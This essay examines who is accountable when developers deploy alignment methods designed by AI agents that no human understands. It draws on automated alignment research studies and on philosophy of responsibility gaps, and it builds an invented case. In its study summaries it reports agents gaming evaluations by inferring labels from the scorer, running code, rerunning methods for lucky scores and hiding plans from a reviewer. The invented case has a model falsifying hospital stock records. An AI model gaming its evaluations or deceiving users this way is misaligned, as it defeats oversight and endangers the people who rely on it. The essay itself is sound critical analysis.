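# Accountability for deploying alignment methods that no human understands

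## Alignment methods found by AI, and what accountability requires

AI alignment is the work of getting an AI system to behave as its developers intend. It is needed because of how developers build large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A training program adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until its outputs score well on some measure, and no programmer writes out the rules of its behaviour. A model that scores well may still flatter its users, assert falsehoods under pressure, or help with a dangerous request when somebody presents it as part of a story. An alignment method is any training procedure, test or safeguard that developers use against such behaviour. Alignment in this sense concerns a system's motives and is largely separate from its ability or goodness. For example, *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, an article in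 the news outlet Transformer, describes a system that runs a huge phishing campaign for a scammer as aligned with that scammer.

For most of the field's short history, a small number of people did alignment research themselves. Transformer estimates that about 100 people worked full time on catastrophic risks from AI when OpenAI introduced GPT-1, its first model in the line that led to ChatGPT, and about 600 by 2025, still a small fraction of AI research. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all claim that their models already contribute to their own development. The main reason for handing part of safety research to AI as well is the fear that it will fall behind if AI speeds up the development of capable systems while safety research continues at a human pace. OpenAI's Superalignment team, since disbanded, gave another reason in 2023, arguing that existing techniques rely on people supervising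 AI and that people will not reliably supervise systems much smarter than they are. The team aimed to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human level.

How much alignment work AI can take over depends on the kind of work. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, distinguishes three kinds: running experiments, the more conceptual job of working out what to aim for and how to measure it, and the direct work of making a particular system more aligned. He thinks experiments are the most obvious fit for current AI agents, meaning models that can use a computer and carry out long tasks on their own. The two main studies so far, both from 2026, cover only experiments and direct work, on problems where a numerical score shows whether the agent has succeeded.

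### What the automated researchers did

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that they had given a team of AI agents a single alignment problem. Part of the work was done in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The problem, weak-to-strong supervision, is a small-scale stand-in for people supervising systems smarter than themselves. A weak model plays the human and labels training examples, making many mistakes, and a stronger model learns from those labels. The aim is for the strong model to perform as well as it would have with correct labels.

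Their measure is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (score of the strong model trained under the method − score of the weak teacher) ÷ (score of the strong model trained on correct labels − score of the weak teacher)

A PGR of 0 means that the strong model does no better than its teacher, and 1 means that it does as well as if it had been trained on correct labels. Suppose the teacher gets 60% of the test questions right and the strong model would get 80% with correct labels. A method that brings the strong model to 75% has a PGR of 0.75.

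The teacher model had half a billion parameters and the student had four billion, both tiny by current standards. The main task was to judge which of two chat replies is better. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached a PGR of 0.23. The researchers then set nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to work. Each copy had an isolated workspace, a forum for sharing findings with the others, a store for code, and a remote server that scored each attempt. Each was also given a different, deliberately vague starting direction, because agents without one quickly settled on similar ideas. Nobody told the agents what steps to take. Their best method reached a PGR of 0.97 after five days and 800 combined hours of work, which cost about $18,000.

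The researchers next tested the methods on mathematics and coding tasks that the agents had not used to develop them. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary for general readers. The runner-up scored 0.75 on mathematics and made performance on coding worse. A trial on Claude Sonnet 4, with the company's production training system, produced a gain of half a point, which is within the noise. Anthropic describes the method in that trial as the agents' most effective one, but Wen and colleagues identify it as a method that had reached 0.78 on the small models. Wen and colleagues suspect that they set up the trial badly, and they tried only one idea. Still, the April evidence for the agents' skill comes from two small models and a problem that the researchers chose because it has a single clear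 score.

The agents also cheated. On the mathematics task, one noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually right, so it skipped the teacher. On the coding task, where the model had to predict whether a program was correct, agents simply ran the program. Others flipped their answer to a single test question and inferred the correct label from whether the overall score rose or fell. The researchers had not predicted these tricks, and new ones appeared after they patched the old ones. Anthropic says that it detected and disqualified the entries. Wen and colleagues also report that methods that exploited patterns in the mathematics and coding data did well on test questions unlike the training ones, namely mathematics questions from a different source and harder coding questions. Researchers therefore could not use a good score on fresh questions to distinguish a real method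 from a shortcut. Anthropic wants people to inspect the agents' methods as well as their results, but that check fails if nobody can follow the method.

In April people could still understand the methods that AI agents found. The strangest method that Wen and colleagues describe, which they call alien, uses the way the strong model groups similar examples internally. It checks whether the weak teacher's label for an example agrees with the labels of its neighbours, combines this with three other signals, and discards the worst-scoring half of the examples. A human researcher might never have tried this, but a human can explain what it does and suggest why it might help. The researchers report that checking the agents' ideas took them far less time than inventing such ideas would have. They expect this to change if developers reward agents for outcomes alone. Anthropic uses the phrase "alien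 science" for a future in which people can no longer verify the models' ideas or notice that something has corrupted them. An opaque alignment method, one for which no human can say why it works or when it would stop working, is therefore still a forecast, and no developer has announced deploying one.

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner published a follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, in which agents tried to fix ten actual failures instead of a stand-in problem. These included deception, sycophancy (caving in to what the user believes), hallucination and susceptibility to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into giving harmful help). For each failure, one group of agents surveyed the literature, then five more agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a method, write it up, train a small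 open model for about half an hour on one chip, and send the result to a separate evaluator. The evaluator measured how much the method had closed the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score on each of three to five benchmarks. It then took the geometric mean of these fractions, so a method that left even one benchmark unimproved got zero overall. It also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general ability.

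According to Anthropic's summary, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. All ten beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. The gains also mostly held up under Petri, a tool in which one AI model probes another in long adversarial conversations. The check on general ability was coarse. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten methods, by roughly 10 to 12 points for five of them, but the methods still passed because the samples were small. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their check rules out a collapse in ability but does not establish that ability is unchanged.

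Chen and colleagues also recruited 28 people with at least a year in technical AI safety, each with a published paper on one of the failures, and gave them up to eight hours to propose a method. On all seven failures for which people submitted ideas, the agents' best method beat the best human one, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human proposals closed 20% on average, though the best human proposal did much better than that. The people submitted an idea once and never saw how it performed, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 scored attempts, which inflates it. Chen and colleagues decline to call it a direct comparison. The experiment shows that agents with about 150 tries beat experts with one, but not whether the agents or anyone else understood why the winning methods worked.

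A final experiment was closer to a real product than the Sonnet 4 trial. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 5 repair an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, from before most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried over 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best, a set of about 2,400 training examples, closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. However, Sonnet 5 could only write training data, not devise new training methods, and it had tuned its solutions against the same kind of audit that produced the 65% figure.

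The August team tried to keep the methods readable. Before each training run, the agent had to write a short paper describing the method, its motivation and its data. The system froze that text before any results came in, and a second AI model checked that the code did what the paper described. The agents produced 1,601 methods, too many for people to rerun, so people relied mainly on the papers to follow what had happened. It also helped that most of the methods were familiar. On sycophancy, 98% of them used one published technique. But the methods grew more complex over the course of a run, and when the researchers accepted only proposals that another model rated as novel, the resulting method did much better on audits for power-seeking and worse on audits for sycophancy. Current agents thus seem to default to familiar methods, and a developer who expects better results from unfamiliar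 ones can steer them away from that default.

A monitoring model flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%) for cheating. In most of these cases, agents reran the same method to get a lucky score, and in a few they tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the 39 became a reported result. Chen and colleagues caution that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that their findings cover only failures that have a benchmark. They also cite a warning from Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute that an automated researcher's errors may go undetected in work that people find hard to judge.

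### Three kinds of opacity

A system can be opaque for different reasons, which call for different remedies. *How the machine thinks* (Burrell, 2016) distinguishes three sources of opacity in systems that classify and rank, such as spam filters and credit scores: deliberate secrecy by a company or state, the observer's lack of technical training, and the nature of machine learning itself and the scale at which it runs. The same distinctions apply to alignment methods.

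- **A secret method.** The developer understands it and will not show it. A court order, or a confidential inspection, would fix this.
- **A specialists' method.** It is open to view, but only people with the right training can follow it. For most readers the April methods belong here. An affected person, a judge or a member of parliament can get help from an expert.
- **A method nobody follows.** Disclosure hands over code that the recipient cannot account for either, and no expert is available to translate.

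Burrell was writing about what happens inside a model when it classifies something, whereas an opaque alignment method is a procedure for shaping the model that nobody understands. Developers already release models whose individual answers nobody can trace, and they defend this partly by explaining the logic of their training methods. They can't use that defence for an alignment method they don't understand.

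No training method for a large model has a complete theory behind it, but a rough account of how one works can still be useful. In the April study, the runner-up method failed on coding, and Wen and colleagues could explain why. It relied heavily on the strong model's own untrained guesses, which were much worse for code than for mathematics. Anyone who knew this could have guessed where the method would fail before running it. Users of an opaque method can't make that prediction and discover its weaknesses only by using it.

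### An invented case

Suppose a fictional developer called Tolland sets AI agents to search for a better way to train its next model. The agents find a procedure that scores higher than anything Tolland's staff have devised. The engineers can read every line of the code and run it. They can list the quantities it computes from the model's internals and the order in which it uses them to adjust the training. The trained model passes all 3,000 of Tolland's test scenarios. But no one, at Tolland or elsewhere, can explain why these computations produce a well-behaved model or in what circumstances they would fail to.

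Tolland releases the model. Nobody has acted in bad faith or hidden anything, and if Tolland published the code, outsiders would understand the method no better than Tolland does. The agents do not appear to have gamed the tests, but with a method like this it is hard to know how well anyone could tell.

### What it means to be accountable

Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, defines accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. An actor can be a person or an organisation. A forum can be a court, a parliament, an audit office, a superior or a journalist, and it need not be the actor's boss. Bovens wanted a definition that people could check cases against, because in everyday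 politics "accountability" is often little more than a word of praise for institutions that behave well.

Bovens requires that consequences be possible, since otherwise an actor is merely volunteering information, but the forum need not impose them itself. An ombudsman who can only expose a failing still counts if someone else, such as a parliament, can act on it. Bovens also holds that transparency is not enough. If Tolland posts its code and its 3,000 test results online, it has not yet accounted to anyone, because a particular body must be able to call it in, question it and act on the answers. Bovens had European Union officials and agencies in mind, and a private company may have no such body above it. However, his definition allows informal and even self-imposed obligations, such as a voluntary audit.

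This definition requires the actor to explain its *conduct*. Although Tolland's procedure is inexplicable, the company can still explain why it let agents design the training, how it chose the 3,000 scenarios, who approved the release and what they knew at the time. An account is therefore possible even when the method is opaque. But any competent forum will ask early on why Tolland expected the model to behave in situations unlike the ones it had tested, and the opacity of the method takes away the best answer. Tolland can offer little beyond its test record.

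Accountability also differs from responsibility, a word that people use in several senses at once. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes these senses with a scheme adapted from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart.

Causal responsibility is the least demanding sense of responsibility. An actor is causally responsible for an event if its contribution was a necessary part of some set of conditions that together were enough to bring the event about. If Tolland's model later harms someone because the training failed, the agents that designed the procedure, the engineers who ran it and the managers who approved the release could all be causally responsible, whether or not any of them is to blame.

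Role-responsibility consists of the tasks and the moral or legal duties that come with a position. Porter and colleagues think it unfair to impose such a duty unless it is clear, suits the context, does not clash with the holder's other duties and is feasible in practice. Tolland could write into its safety chief's job description that she must understand every training method before release, but that duty is not feasible for this method. She would have to refuse the release to take the duty seriously, and if she approved it anyway, the company would mostly have arranged who will take the blame.

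Legal liability means exposure to punishment or to a claim for compensation, and its conditions depend on the branch of law. A negligence claim requires a duty of care, a breach of that duty, and harm caused by the breach. Under strict liability, a party must pay whether or not it was at fault, so no breach is required.

Moral responsibility requires more than causation. For Porter and colleagues, the actor must have caused the outcome through a voluntary choice, free of duress (the control condition), and must have been able to reasonably foresee the consequences, rather than acting in ignorance (the knowledge condition). Blame also requires that the actor fell short of some moral duty. They call this last step "moral accountability", which is confusing because accountability in Bovens's sense doesn't imply blame, and his forum may hear an account and approve of it.

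AI systems can cause outcomes and carry out tasks, but Porter and colleagues follow the usual view that these systems bear no legal or moral responsibility. That leaves only Tolland and its people to hold responsible. Tolland's managers chose freely to release the model, so they seem to meet the control condition for that decision. It is less clear whether they meet the knowledge condition, because they could not foresee the particular failure but knew that they could not. If that ignorance excuses them, there is a responsibility gap, meaning that someone ought to answer morally for the harm but no one meets the conditions for doing so.

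## Whether anyone can be responsible when the method fails

Suppose Tolland's model fails. Eight months after its release, a public hospital is using it to order drugs and keep the stock records. A delivery goes missing, and the model hides the shortage by altering the records. A patient misses several doses of a blood thinner and has a stroke. Hundreds of Tolland's 3,000 test scenarios were about deception, and the model passed them all, but none of them involved a pharmacy or a missing delivery. Nobody can say why the training did not prevent this, because nobody understands how the training works.

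Many people contributed to the stroke, and each can say with some justification that they could not have foreseen it. Philosophers have debated for two decades whether that excuses everyone when a machine learns its own behaviour. The question is harder when no one understands the alignment method.

### The argument for a gap

The term "responsibility gap" comes from Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004). Matthias starts with ordinary machines, where the manufacturer specifies what the machine will do, usually in a manual, and a person who operates it accordingly takes on responsibility for the results. If the machine departs from the specification, responsibility returns to the manufacturer. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is to blame for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its manufacturer is to blame.

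He argues that learning machines break this arrangement, roughly as follows:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she had enough control over it. She must have known the relevant facts, decided freely and had suitable alternatives to choose from.
2. The makers and operators of a learning machine cannot predict what it will do in a particular situation, so they do not have enough control over it.
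3. It is therefore unjust to hold them responsible for what it does there.
4. No one else has more control than they do, so no one is responsible.

The first step combines the control condition and the knowledge condition that Porter and colleagues set out. Few people in the debate reject it, and the dispute is mostly about whether the third step follows from the second.

Matthias gives the example of an office tower whose elevators learn from traffic patterns to shorten waiting times. An elevator leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and the meeting he misses costs a considerable sum of money. The manufacturer can reply that the elevator has changed its own settings since installation, and may even be able to prove that the algorithm will eventually minimize waiting times. But a system that learns by trial and error has to make errors along the way, and the proof does not show which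 passengers will be delayed. The manufacturer could neither predict nor prevent this delay, so Matthias thinks it unjust to hold the manufacturer responsible.

He concedes in a footnote that the manufacturer might still be responsible for selling such elevators at all, if the manual did not properly warn of their dangers. He sets this aside as a different point and adds that there may have been no safe alternative to sell. He applies a similar condition to a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places without a pathologist, excusing the programmer for a wrong diagnosis if people clearly knew the machine's limitations beforehand. Tolland can't easily meet either condition. It doesn't know its method's limitations, so it can't warn of them, and the manual can say only that nobody understands the training.

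### Two layers that nobody understands

Tolland has less of an excuse than the elevator company in one respect. The elevator keeps learning after installation, so its maker can never test it in the state in which it fails. Tolland's model stopped learning when its training ended, so the hospital used the same model that Tolland had tested.

The case fits the argument well in another respect. Matthias describes how programmers have lost control by stages. Someone who writes a conventional program writes every statement and can explain how the whole program works. Someone who trains a neural network can find out what it has learned only by trying inputs and watching the outputs. In genetic programming, which breeds programs by simulated evolution, a machine writes the program itself, and Matthias calls this "an additional layer of obscurity". Tolland's agents did something comparable when they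 wrote the procedure that shaped the model. But Matthias assumes that people who can read a conventional program can also explain it, which isn't true of Tolland's procedure.

Tolland is therefore relying on a model that nobody understands, as is true of every large language model on the market, and on a safety method that nobody understands either. A developer that understands its method can give some reason to expect the model to behave well in a pharmacy where it was never tested. It might explain, for example, that the training covered many kinds of record-keeping and rewarded the model for reporting bad news in all of them. Tolland has only its test results, so it cannot tell whether the method made the model honest in general or only in situations that resemble the tests.

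Because of this second layer, Tolland could foresee less than a developer with a familiar method could have, which strengthens its defence. But Tolland also knew how little it could foresee and went ahead anyway, which weakens the defence.

Tolland will point to its 3,000 passes. Matthias argues in a footnote about similar evidence that even if 97% of elevators run within 1% of their best performance, this doesn't guarantee against errors and so doesn't usefully answer the question of responsibility. This seems too strong. A manufacturer who knows that 3% of its elevators run badly knows that some passengers will have to wait, and it can warn them, insure against the cost or improve the product. Tolland's pass rate, however, describes scenarios that its own staff wrote, and the company has no comparable figure for hospitals.

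### Blame for the decision to release

A drunk driver may be unable to control his car when he hits someone. People still blame him because he chose to drink knowing that he would be driving. Philosophers call this tracing, which grounds responsibility for a later harm in an earlier choice that the person controlled and understood. Tolland's managers could not control what the model did in the pharmacy, but they did control whether to release it, and they knew that nobody understood how it had been made safe. Tracing thus starts from the point that Matthias left in his footnote, that a maker may be responsible for selling the machine.

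Gong (2025) turns this into a rule in *Closing the Responsibility Gap*. Where no one seems responsible for a bad outcome, Gong would assign responsibility primarily to people who voluntarily exercised the control that made the situation uncontrolled and who expected to benefit personally. Gong claims that, in theory, every responsibility gap contains at least one such person. Tolland's managers meet both conditions, since they let agents design the training, released the result and expected to profit. The condition about benefit helps explain why the burden should fall on them and not on the patient, but it may have little to do with blame. Releasing the model would have been just as careless if the managers had given it away and expected nothing in return.

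The usual reply is that the particular harm may still have been unforeseeable. In *Responsibility Before Freedom*, Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke (2023) make this reply to a proposal they call the "moral gambit", under which anyone who deploys a machine knowing that something could go wrong accepts responsibility in advance. They argue that knowing an action could turn out badly isn't enough to make someone responsible for the harm. Their counterexample is a traveller who goes on holiday knowing that criminals might attack her or that her plane might crash. If she takes due care and one of these things happens, she is not responsible for it.

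That is true, but the traveller is a poor match for Tolland. She risked only herself, while Tolland put other people at risk and stood to gain from it. More importantly, the rejoinder depends on how specifically one describes the harm. No one at Tolland could have foreseen that the model would hide a shortage of blood thinners at this hospital, but they could have foreseen that it might deceive somebody in a situation unlike the tests. A drunk driver can't foresee which pedestrian he will hit either, and nobody excuses him for that, because hitting pedestrians is the kind of harm that makes drunk driving wrong. Similarly, deception is the kind of harm that Tolland's training was meant to prevent. The excuse would be better if the model had failed in a way that no one had thought to test for. Opaque methods probably make such surprises more likely, because people who don't know how a method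 works can't predict its side effects.

#### Ignorance and recklessness

Ignorance is an excuse only if the person isn't to blame for it. A doctor who gives penicillin to an allergic patient is culpably ignorant if the allergy was on the chart and she never looked. Part of Tolland's ignorance is different, because nothing it could have looked up would have explained why the method works. But its managers were also ignorant of things they could have found out by trying the model in a simulated pharmacy, or by training several models with the same method and looking for shared odd behaviour. To the extent that Tolland skipped practical checks like these, its ignorance is as culpable as the doctor's.

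Recklessness fits the rest of the case better. A reckless person consciously takes a substantial risk without adequate justification. She doesn't need to know what will go wrong, so a developer who is aware of its own ignorance can still be reckless. This is hard to apply to Tolland because nobody can say how substantial the risk was, which is a general problem with opaque methods. Tolland may also have had a justification.

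Its best defence is that the methods its staff understood scored worse. This is plausible, because in the August 2026 experiment the agents' best method against deception did far better than the average human proposal, although the comparison favoured the agents. If something similar was true at Tolland, a model with the older training might have deceived more hospitals and injured more patients. Matthias similarly remarks that the elevator company may have had nothing safer to sell.

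However, Tolland had more than two options. It could have delayed the release, forbidden uses such as drug ordering, or sold the model only to customers who would check its work. Matthias argues that society can't do without learning machines in fields such as planetary exploration and medical diagnosis. Even if he is right, society might still have been able to wait a year for this one. The comparison of scores is also weaker than it looks, because it assumes that both methods would do as well in hospitals as in the tests. People have a basis for judging where that assumption fails only for the method they understand.

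Whether Tolland's managers deserve blame depends heavily on what they did about their ignorance. If they sold the model for any purpose without a warning, tracing gives good grounds to blame them for the stroke. If they ran every test they could think of, told customers plainly that nobody understood the training, and barred the model from work where an undetected lie could injure someone, it is hard to say what they did wrong. The hospital that ignored the restriction may then be to blame. If the hospital also had a good excuse, there would be a real gap in responsibility.

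One might refuse Tolland the excuse for a practical reason, which is that developers who could escape blame by not understanding their methods would have less reason to study them. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, raise this worry about AI in general, namely that the more easily people can legitimately avoid blame, the weaker their incentive to prevent harm. This is a good reason for a company or a regulator to set demanding rules in advance, but it doesn't establish that a manager who followed the rules deserves blame.

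### Whether a gap would matter

Some philosophers think the debate is overblown. Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), denies that technology has opened a responsibility gap. He therefore disagrees both with pessimists, some of whom want a moratorium on AI systems, and with optimists who hope to bridge the gap. According to Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke, he regards moral responsibility as a flexible process that can already deal with new technology. They also report that Peter Königs doubts whether it is clear when responsibility gaps occur, and whether they would matter morally if they did. Danaher, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), goes further and argues that some gaps are welcome.

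Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss a more developed version of this view, by Simpson and Müller, who would treat AI like bridges and buildings. These sometimes collapse although no one is culpable, and people accept this if the builders took all reasonable precautions. Simpson and Müller think society should reduce the total risk from a technology, minimise the risk to each person, and insist on a failure rate as low as is technologically feasible. Accidents for which nobody is to blame would then be regrettable but not a moral problem. Matthias himself accepts some cases like this. He thinks that if a technician on Earth loses a remotely driven Mars vehicle in a sandstorm, nobody is responsible and society bears the cost.

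Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some culpability gaps are acceptable, but they think this proposal comes close to begging the question, because the dispute is about whether anyone can set standards of reasonable care for AI, as engineers have for bridges. Their objection is especially strong against Tolland. Engineers can calculate how much load to allow for because they know why bridges stand up, but nobody can calculate a safety margin for a training method without some idea of what the method depends on. A low overall failure rate wouldn't settle the matter either. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke point out that an employee who makes far fewer mistakes than average is no less blameworthy when he does commit a wrong.

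Suppose no one is to blame, but the patient receives full compensation, which the law can sometimes order without finding fault, and regulators give developers strong incentives to be careful. Königs's challenge is to say what she would still lack. Plausibly, someone still ought to face her and account for what happened, and that person need not be to blame.

### Answering without being to blame

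Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), argues that when AI causes harm, too many people are responsible rather than too few. By responsibility he means moral answerability, which a person has when others can reasonably ask her to give reasons for what she did. In his view, a person is answerable for a harm if she caused or contributed to it and already had an obligation to guard against harm of that type. He calls this answerability strict because she doesn't have to be at fault, but unlike strict liability, it requires her to give an explanation rather than a payment.

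Kiener's model is a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver would behave appallingly if he called it bad luck and walked away. He owes the parents an account of what happened, an assurance that he took care, and an acknowledgement of his part in it. Kiener explains this with an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner. If I fail to do what I had reason to do, that reason remains as a reason to do the next best thing. A parent who can't take the children to the beach today, as promised, should take them tomorrow or at least apologise. The driver had reason to avoid hitting the child, and answering to the parents is a large part of the next best thing.

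On this account, almost everyone involved with Tolland's model is answerable. The engineers, test designers and managers all helped put it into the hospital and had some duty to guard against its deceiving people. They are answerable even though the method is opaque, because Kiener separates answering from explaining a mechanism. The driver may be able to say little more than that he did his best and failed, and such a short answer can be enough.

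Kiener acknowledges that when so many people are answerable, holding all of them to account isn't feasible, and picking out a few seems arbitrary and unjust. He suggests that someone in a suitable position can take responsibility by declaring it, which gives others permission to hold that person answerable. A company could arrange this beforehand by naming the executive who signs the release.

Those who believe there is a responsibility gap will say that blame is still missing. Kiener replies that a gap requires both an absence of responsibility and a need for it. Nobody thinks there is a responsibility gap in the movement of the planets, because nobody needs to be responsible for it. He thinks it is unclear why people who have a fair system for answering to one another would also need blame, except where an inquiry uncovers real fault.

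This reply works better for the lorry driver than for Tolland. The parents can judge the driver's claim that he took care, because everybody knows roughly what careful driving is, and an inspector can check the brakes. There is no settled standard for the careful use of a method that nobody understands, so when Tolland's executive tells the patient that the company took due care, she has no good way to assess the claim. The executive also can't tell her whether the same thing will happen to someone else next month.

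Opacity also makes it harder to say who is answerable. The managers clearly contributed to the harm, since the model would not have been in the pharmacy if they had not released it. It is less clear whether the engineers who ran the new training did. The method may have weakened the model's honesty when it handled stock records, or the model might have lied under the old training too. An investigator might be able to tell which if people understood the method. Without that understanding, she could still retrain the model the old way and test it in a copy of the pharmacy, but this would be expensive and settle only this case.

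### Many hands

Responsibility was hard to assign in large organisations long before AI. In what political theorists call the problem of many hands, so many people contribute to an outcome that no individual meets the conditions for blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci stress that bureaucracies and corporations can create responsibility gaps without learning machines, and they criticise Matthias for treating the gap as new. AI adds more participants and makes it harder for each to foresee what the others' work will lead to.

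In Tolland's case, one group of staff chose the score the agents had to maximise, and another wrote the test scenarios. Engineers ran the training and managers approved the release. At the hospital, an administrator bought the model and a pharmacist stopped counting the stock by hand. Each can truthfully say that the result depended on somebody else. *Black Boxes, Clear Duties* (Blog of the APA, 2025) criticises companies for exploiting this kind of complexity. One of its examples is SafeRent, a tenant-screening tool found to disadvantage minority applicants, whose makers replied that it only made recommendations. The article argues that the conditions for responsibility don't disappear because several actors are involved, and that in business uses of AI the deployer typically has decisive control. In the pharmacy, though, control was split between the hospital, which decided what work to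 give the model, and Tolland, which decided how to train it. The hospital knew even less about the training than Tolland did.

AI agents designed the method. In an ordinary inquiry, an investigator would first ask the designer why the design should have worked. Even if that designer had left the company, there would once have been a person who could answer, but Tolland never had one. It can produce logs of what the agents tried, and it could have made them write up their plans in advance, as the August researchers did. Those records would describe the procedure and the agents' stated motives for it, but they would not contain an explanation that anyone could confirm. On the usual view, the agents bear no moral responsibility, so no one is directly responsible for an important part of the work.

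This may not reduce the humans' responsibility. Kiener, following the philosopher Michael Zimmerman, argues that a person's responsibility does not shrink when others share it. If two assassins each fire a bullet and the victim dies only because both hit, each is responsible for the whole death. How much blame each deserves may depend on how much he contributed, which philosophers measure differently depending on their theory of causation. But being answerable does not come in degrees, and a small contribution is enough to make someone answerable.

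If that is right, Tolland's managers don't become less responsible by adding agents to the project. This is easier to accept because the managers created the division of labour, whereas a junior official in a ministry has usually inherited the structure that makes her contribution so small. The managers chose to give the design work to agents, and they could have required a human to understand the result before anyone used it.

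### Whom people blame

Jurors, customers and journalists will assign blame by their own standards, whatever philosophers conclude. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026), people in Britain and the United States read short stories in which an AI system hacks bank accounts, then rated how much blame each party deserved on separate scales from 0 to 100. In the first experiment, with 50 participants, a user asked the AI to make money and the AI chose hacking by itself. Participants gave the AI an average blame rating of 78 and the user 45. In a later experiment, some participants read that the user had ordered the hacking, and they gave the user an average of 87 and the AI 47. People evidently care who chose the harmful means, and are willing to blame a machine more than its user when the machine made that choice.

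Another result bears on the many hands at Tolland. Carro and Lagnado described the AI to some participants as two components, a language model that made the plan and a tool that carried it out. In the version where the user had only asked for money, the average blame for him fell from 50 to 28, although he had done the same thing. Participants rated blame on separate scales, so they could blame the components without blaming him less. The two averages come from different groups of people in different experiments, so the size of the drop is uncertain. If the effect is real, people may blame the humans less when a company describes its product as the work of many interacting AI agents.

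The other result concerns developers. One group read that the developer had learned from security tests that its AI could attack banks, and had released it anyway to beat competitors. Another group read that the developer had never run the tests. Participants judged that the two developers had contributed about equally to the outcome and were about equally to blame. This suggests that the public would not much excuse a company for being unaware of a danger it could have discovered. But the stories also differed in what the user had asked for, which may have affected the judgments. Neither developer is much like Tolland, which ran its tests and passed them.

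When the law doesn't allow an AI to be held at fault, any blame people gave it must be reassigned to someone else. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied how people reassign it, using 199 Americans as mock jurors. Each judged two of four accidents, such as an AI system deleting a business's data, and divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the user and the AI itself. Of the 190 who passed the attention checks on both accidents, 69 (36%) gave the AI some of the fault in at least one. One of them put 65% on the AI and none on the company, because the company "wasn't directly involved in the deletion". Whether participants blamed the AI had little to do with how much of a mind they attributed to the AI systems they use themselves.

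The researchers then told all participants that an AI is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the victim, the company and the user. Three participants had first given the same verdict on a leaked manuscript: 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the company's AI. One of them moved the AI's whole share to the company, raising the company's share to 55%. Another spread it among the other three in proportion to their existing shares. The third lowered the company's share to 30% and raised the victim's to 25% and the user's to 45%.

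How common such shifts are depends on the benchmark. If the company should take on all of the AI's fault, then some of it moved to the user or the victim in 71 of the 97 verdicts that had blamed the AI (73%). If spreading it in proportion is acceptable, the user or the victim took on more than their share in 26 of 95 (27%). Nguyen and colleagues did not have a comparison group divide the fault a second time with the AI still on the list, so some of the movement may be people changing their minds. Even at the lower rate, the patient can't assume that people will blame Tolland just because nobody can legally blame the AI. Some may blame the hospital, or the pharmacist who stopped counting the stock.

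Neither experiment tested the second layer. An AI system causes harm in all of these stories, but in none of them did another AI system design the training meant to prevent that harm.

### Which gaps the case opens

So far the discussion has mostly been about blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that this focus is too narrow, and that AI can create gaps in four kinds of responsibility: culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. The hospital case affects each differently.

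Culpability is blameworthiness for wrongdoing, and it depends on what a person intended, knew or controlled. Tolland is culpable if it skipped affordable tests or sold the model for hospital use without a warning. If it did everything anyone could reasonably ask and the model still lied, there may be no one to blame for the stroke.

Moral accountability is the duty to explain one's reasons and actions to other people, whether or not they are looking for someone to blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a doctor who can't explain a diagnosis to her patient because an AI system produced it. Tolland has a large gap in moral accountability, even if the company was careful, because its managers can offer little but their test record to a patient who asks why they trusted the training. The staff can't explain it any better to one another. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci particularly want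 engineers to discuss what they are building and why, but in such a discussion Tolland's engineers would soon have nothing more to contribute.

Public accountability is the duty of public bodies to explain themselves to what Bovens calls a forum. Tolland, a private company, may not have this duty, but the hospital does. If a health minister asks its director why the patient missed her doses, the director has to ask Tolland. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite American states that allocated welfare benefits using software from private contractors, who were unable or unwilling to disclose the reasons for its mistakes. A law could require unwilling contractors to disclose what they know. But even if Tolland handed over everything it has, the director would still be unable to tell the minister why the safeguard failed.

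Active responsibility is the forward-looking duty to prevent harm and promote good outcomes. People can fall short of it because they don't realise they have the duty, or because they know they have it but lack the ability or motivation to carry it out. Tolland's staff may know that they ought to prevent deception and be highly motivated to do so, but they lack the ability. After the stroke they can add pharmacies to the test scenarios, but they don't know whether the next failure is more likely in a bank, in a school or in a very long conversation, because they don't know what the method depends on. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci recommend designing systems, together with the organisations around them, to fit the reasons and capacities of the people in charge. Tolland did the opposite when it adopted a method that was beyond the capacities of everyone who had to answer for it. This gap in active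 responsibility already existed on the day of the release, eight months before anyone was hurt.

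## What a developer can vouch for without understanding the method

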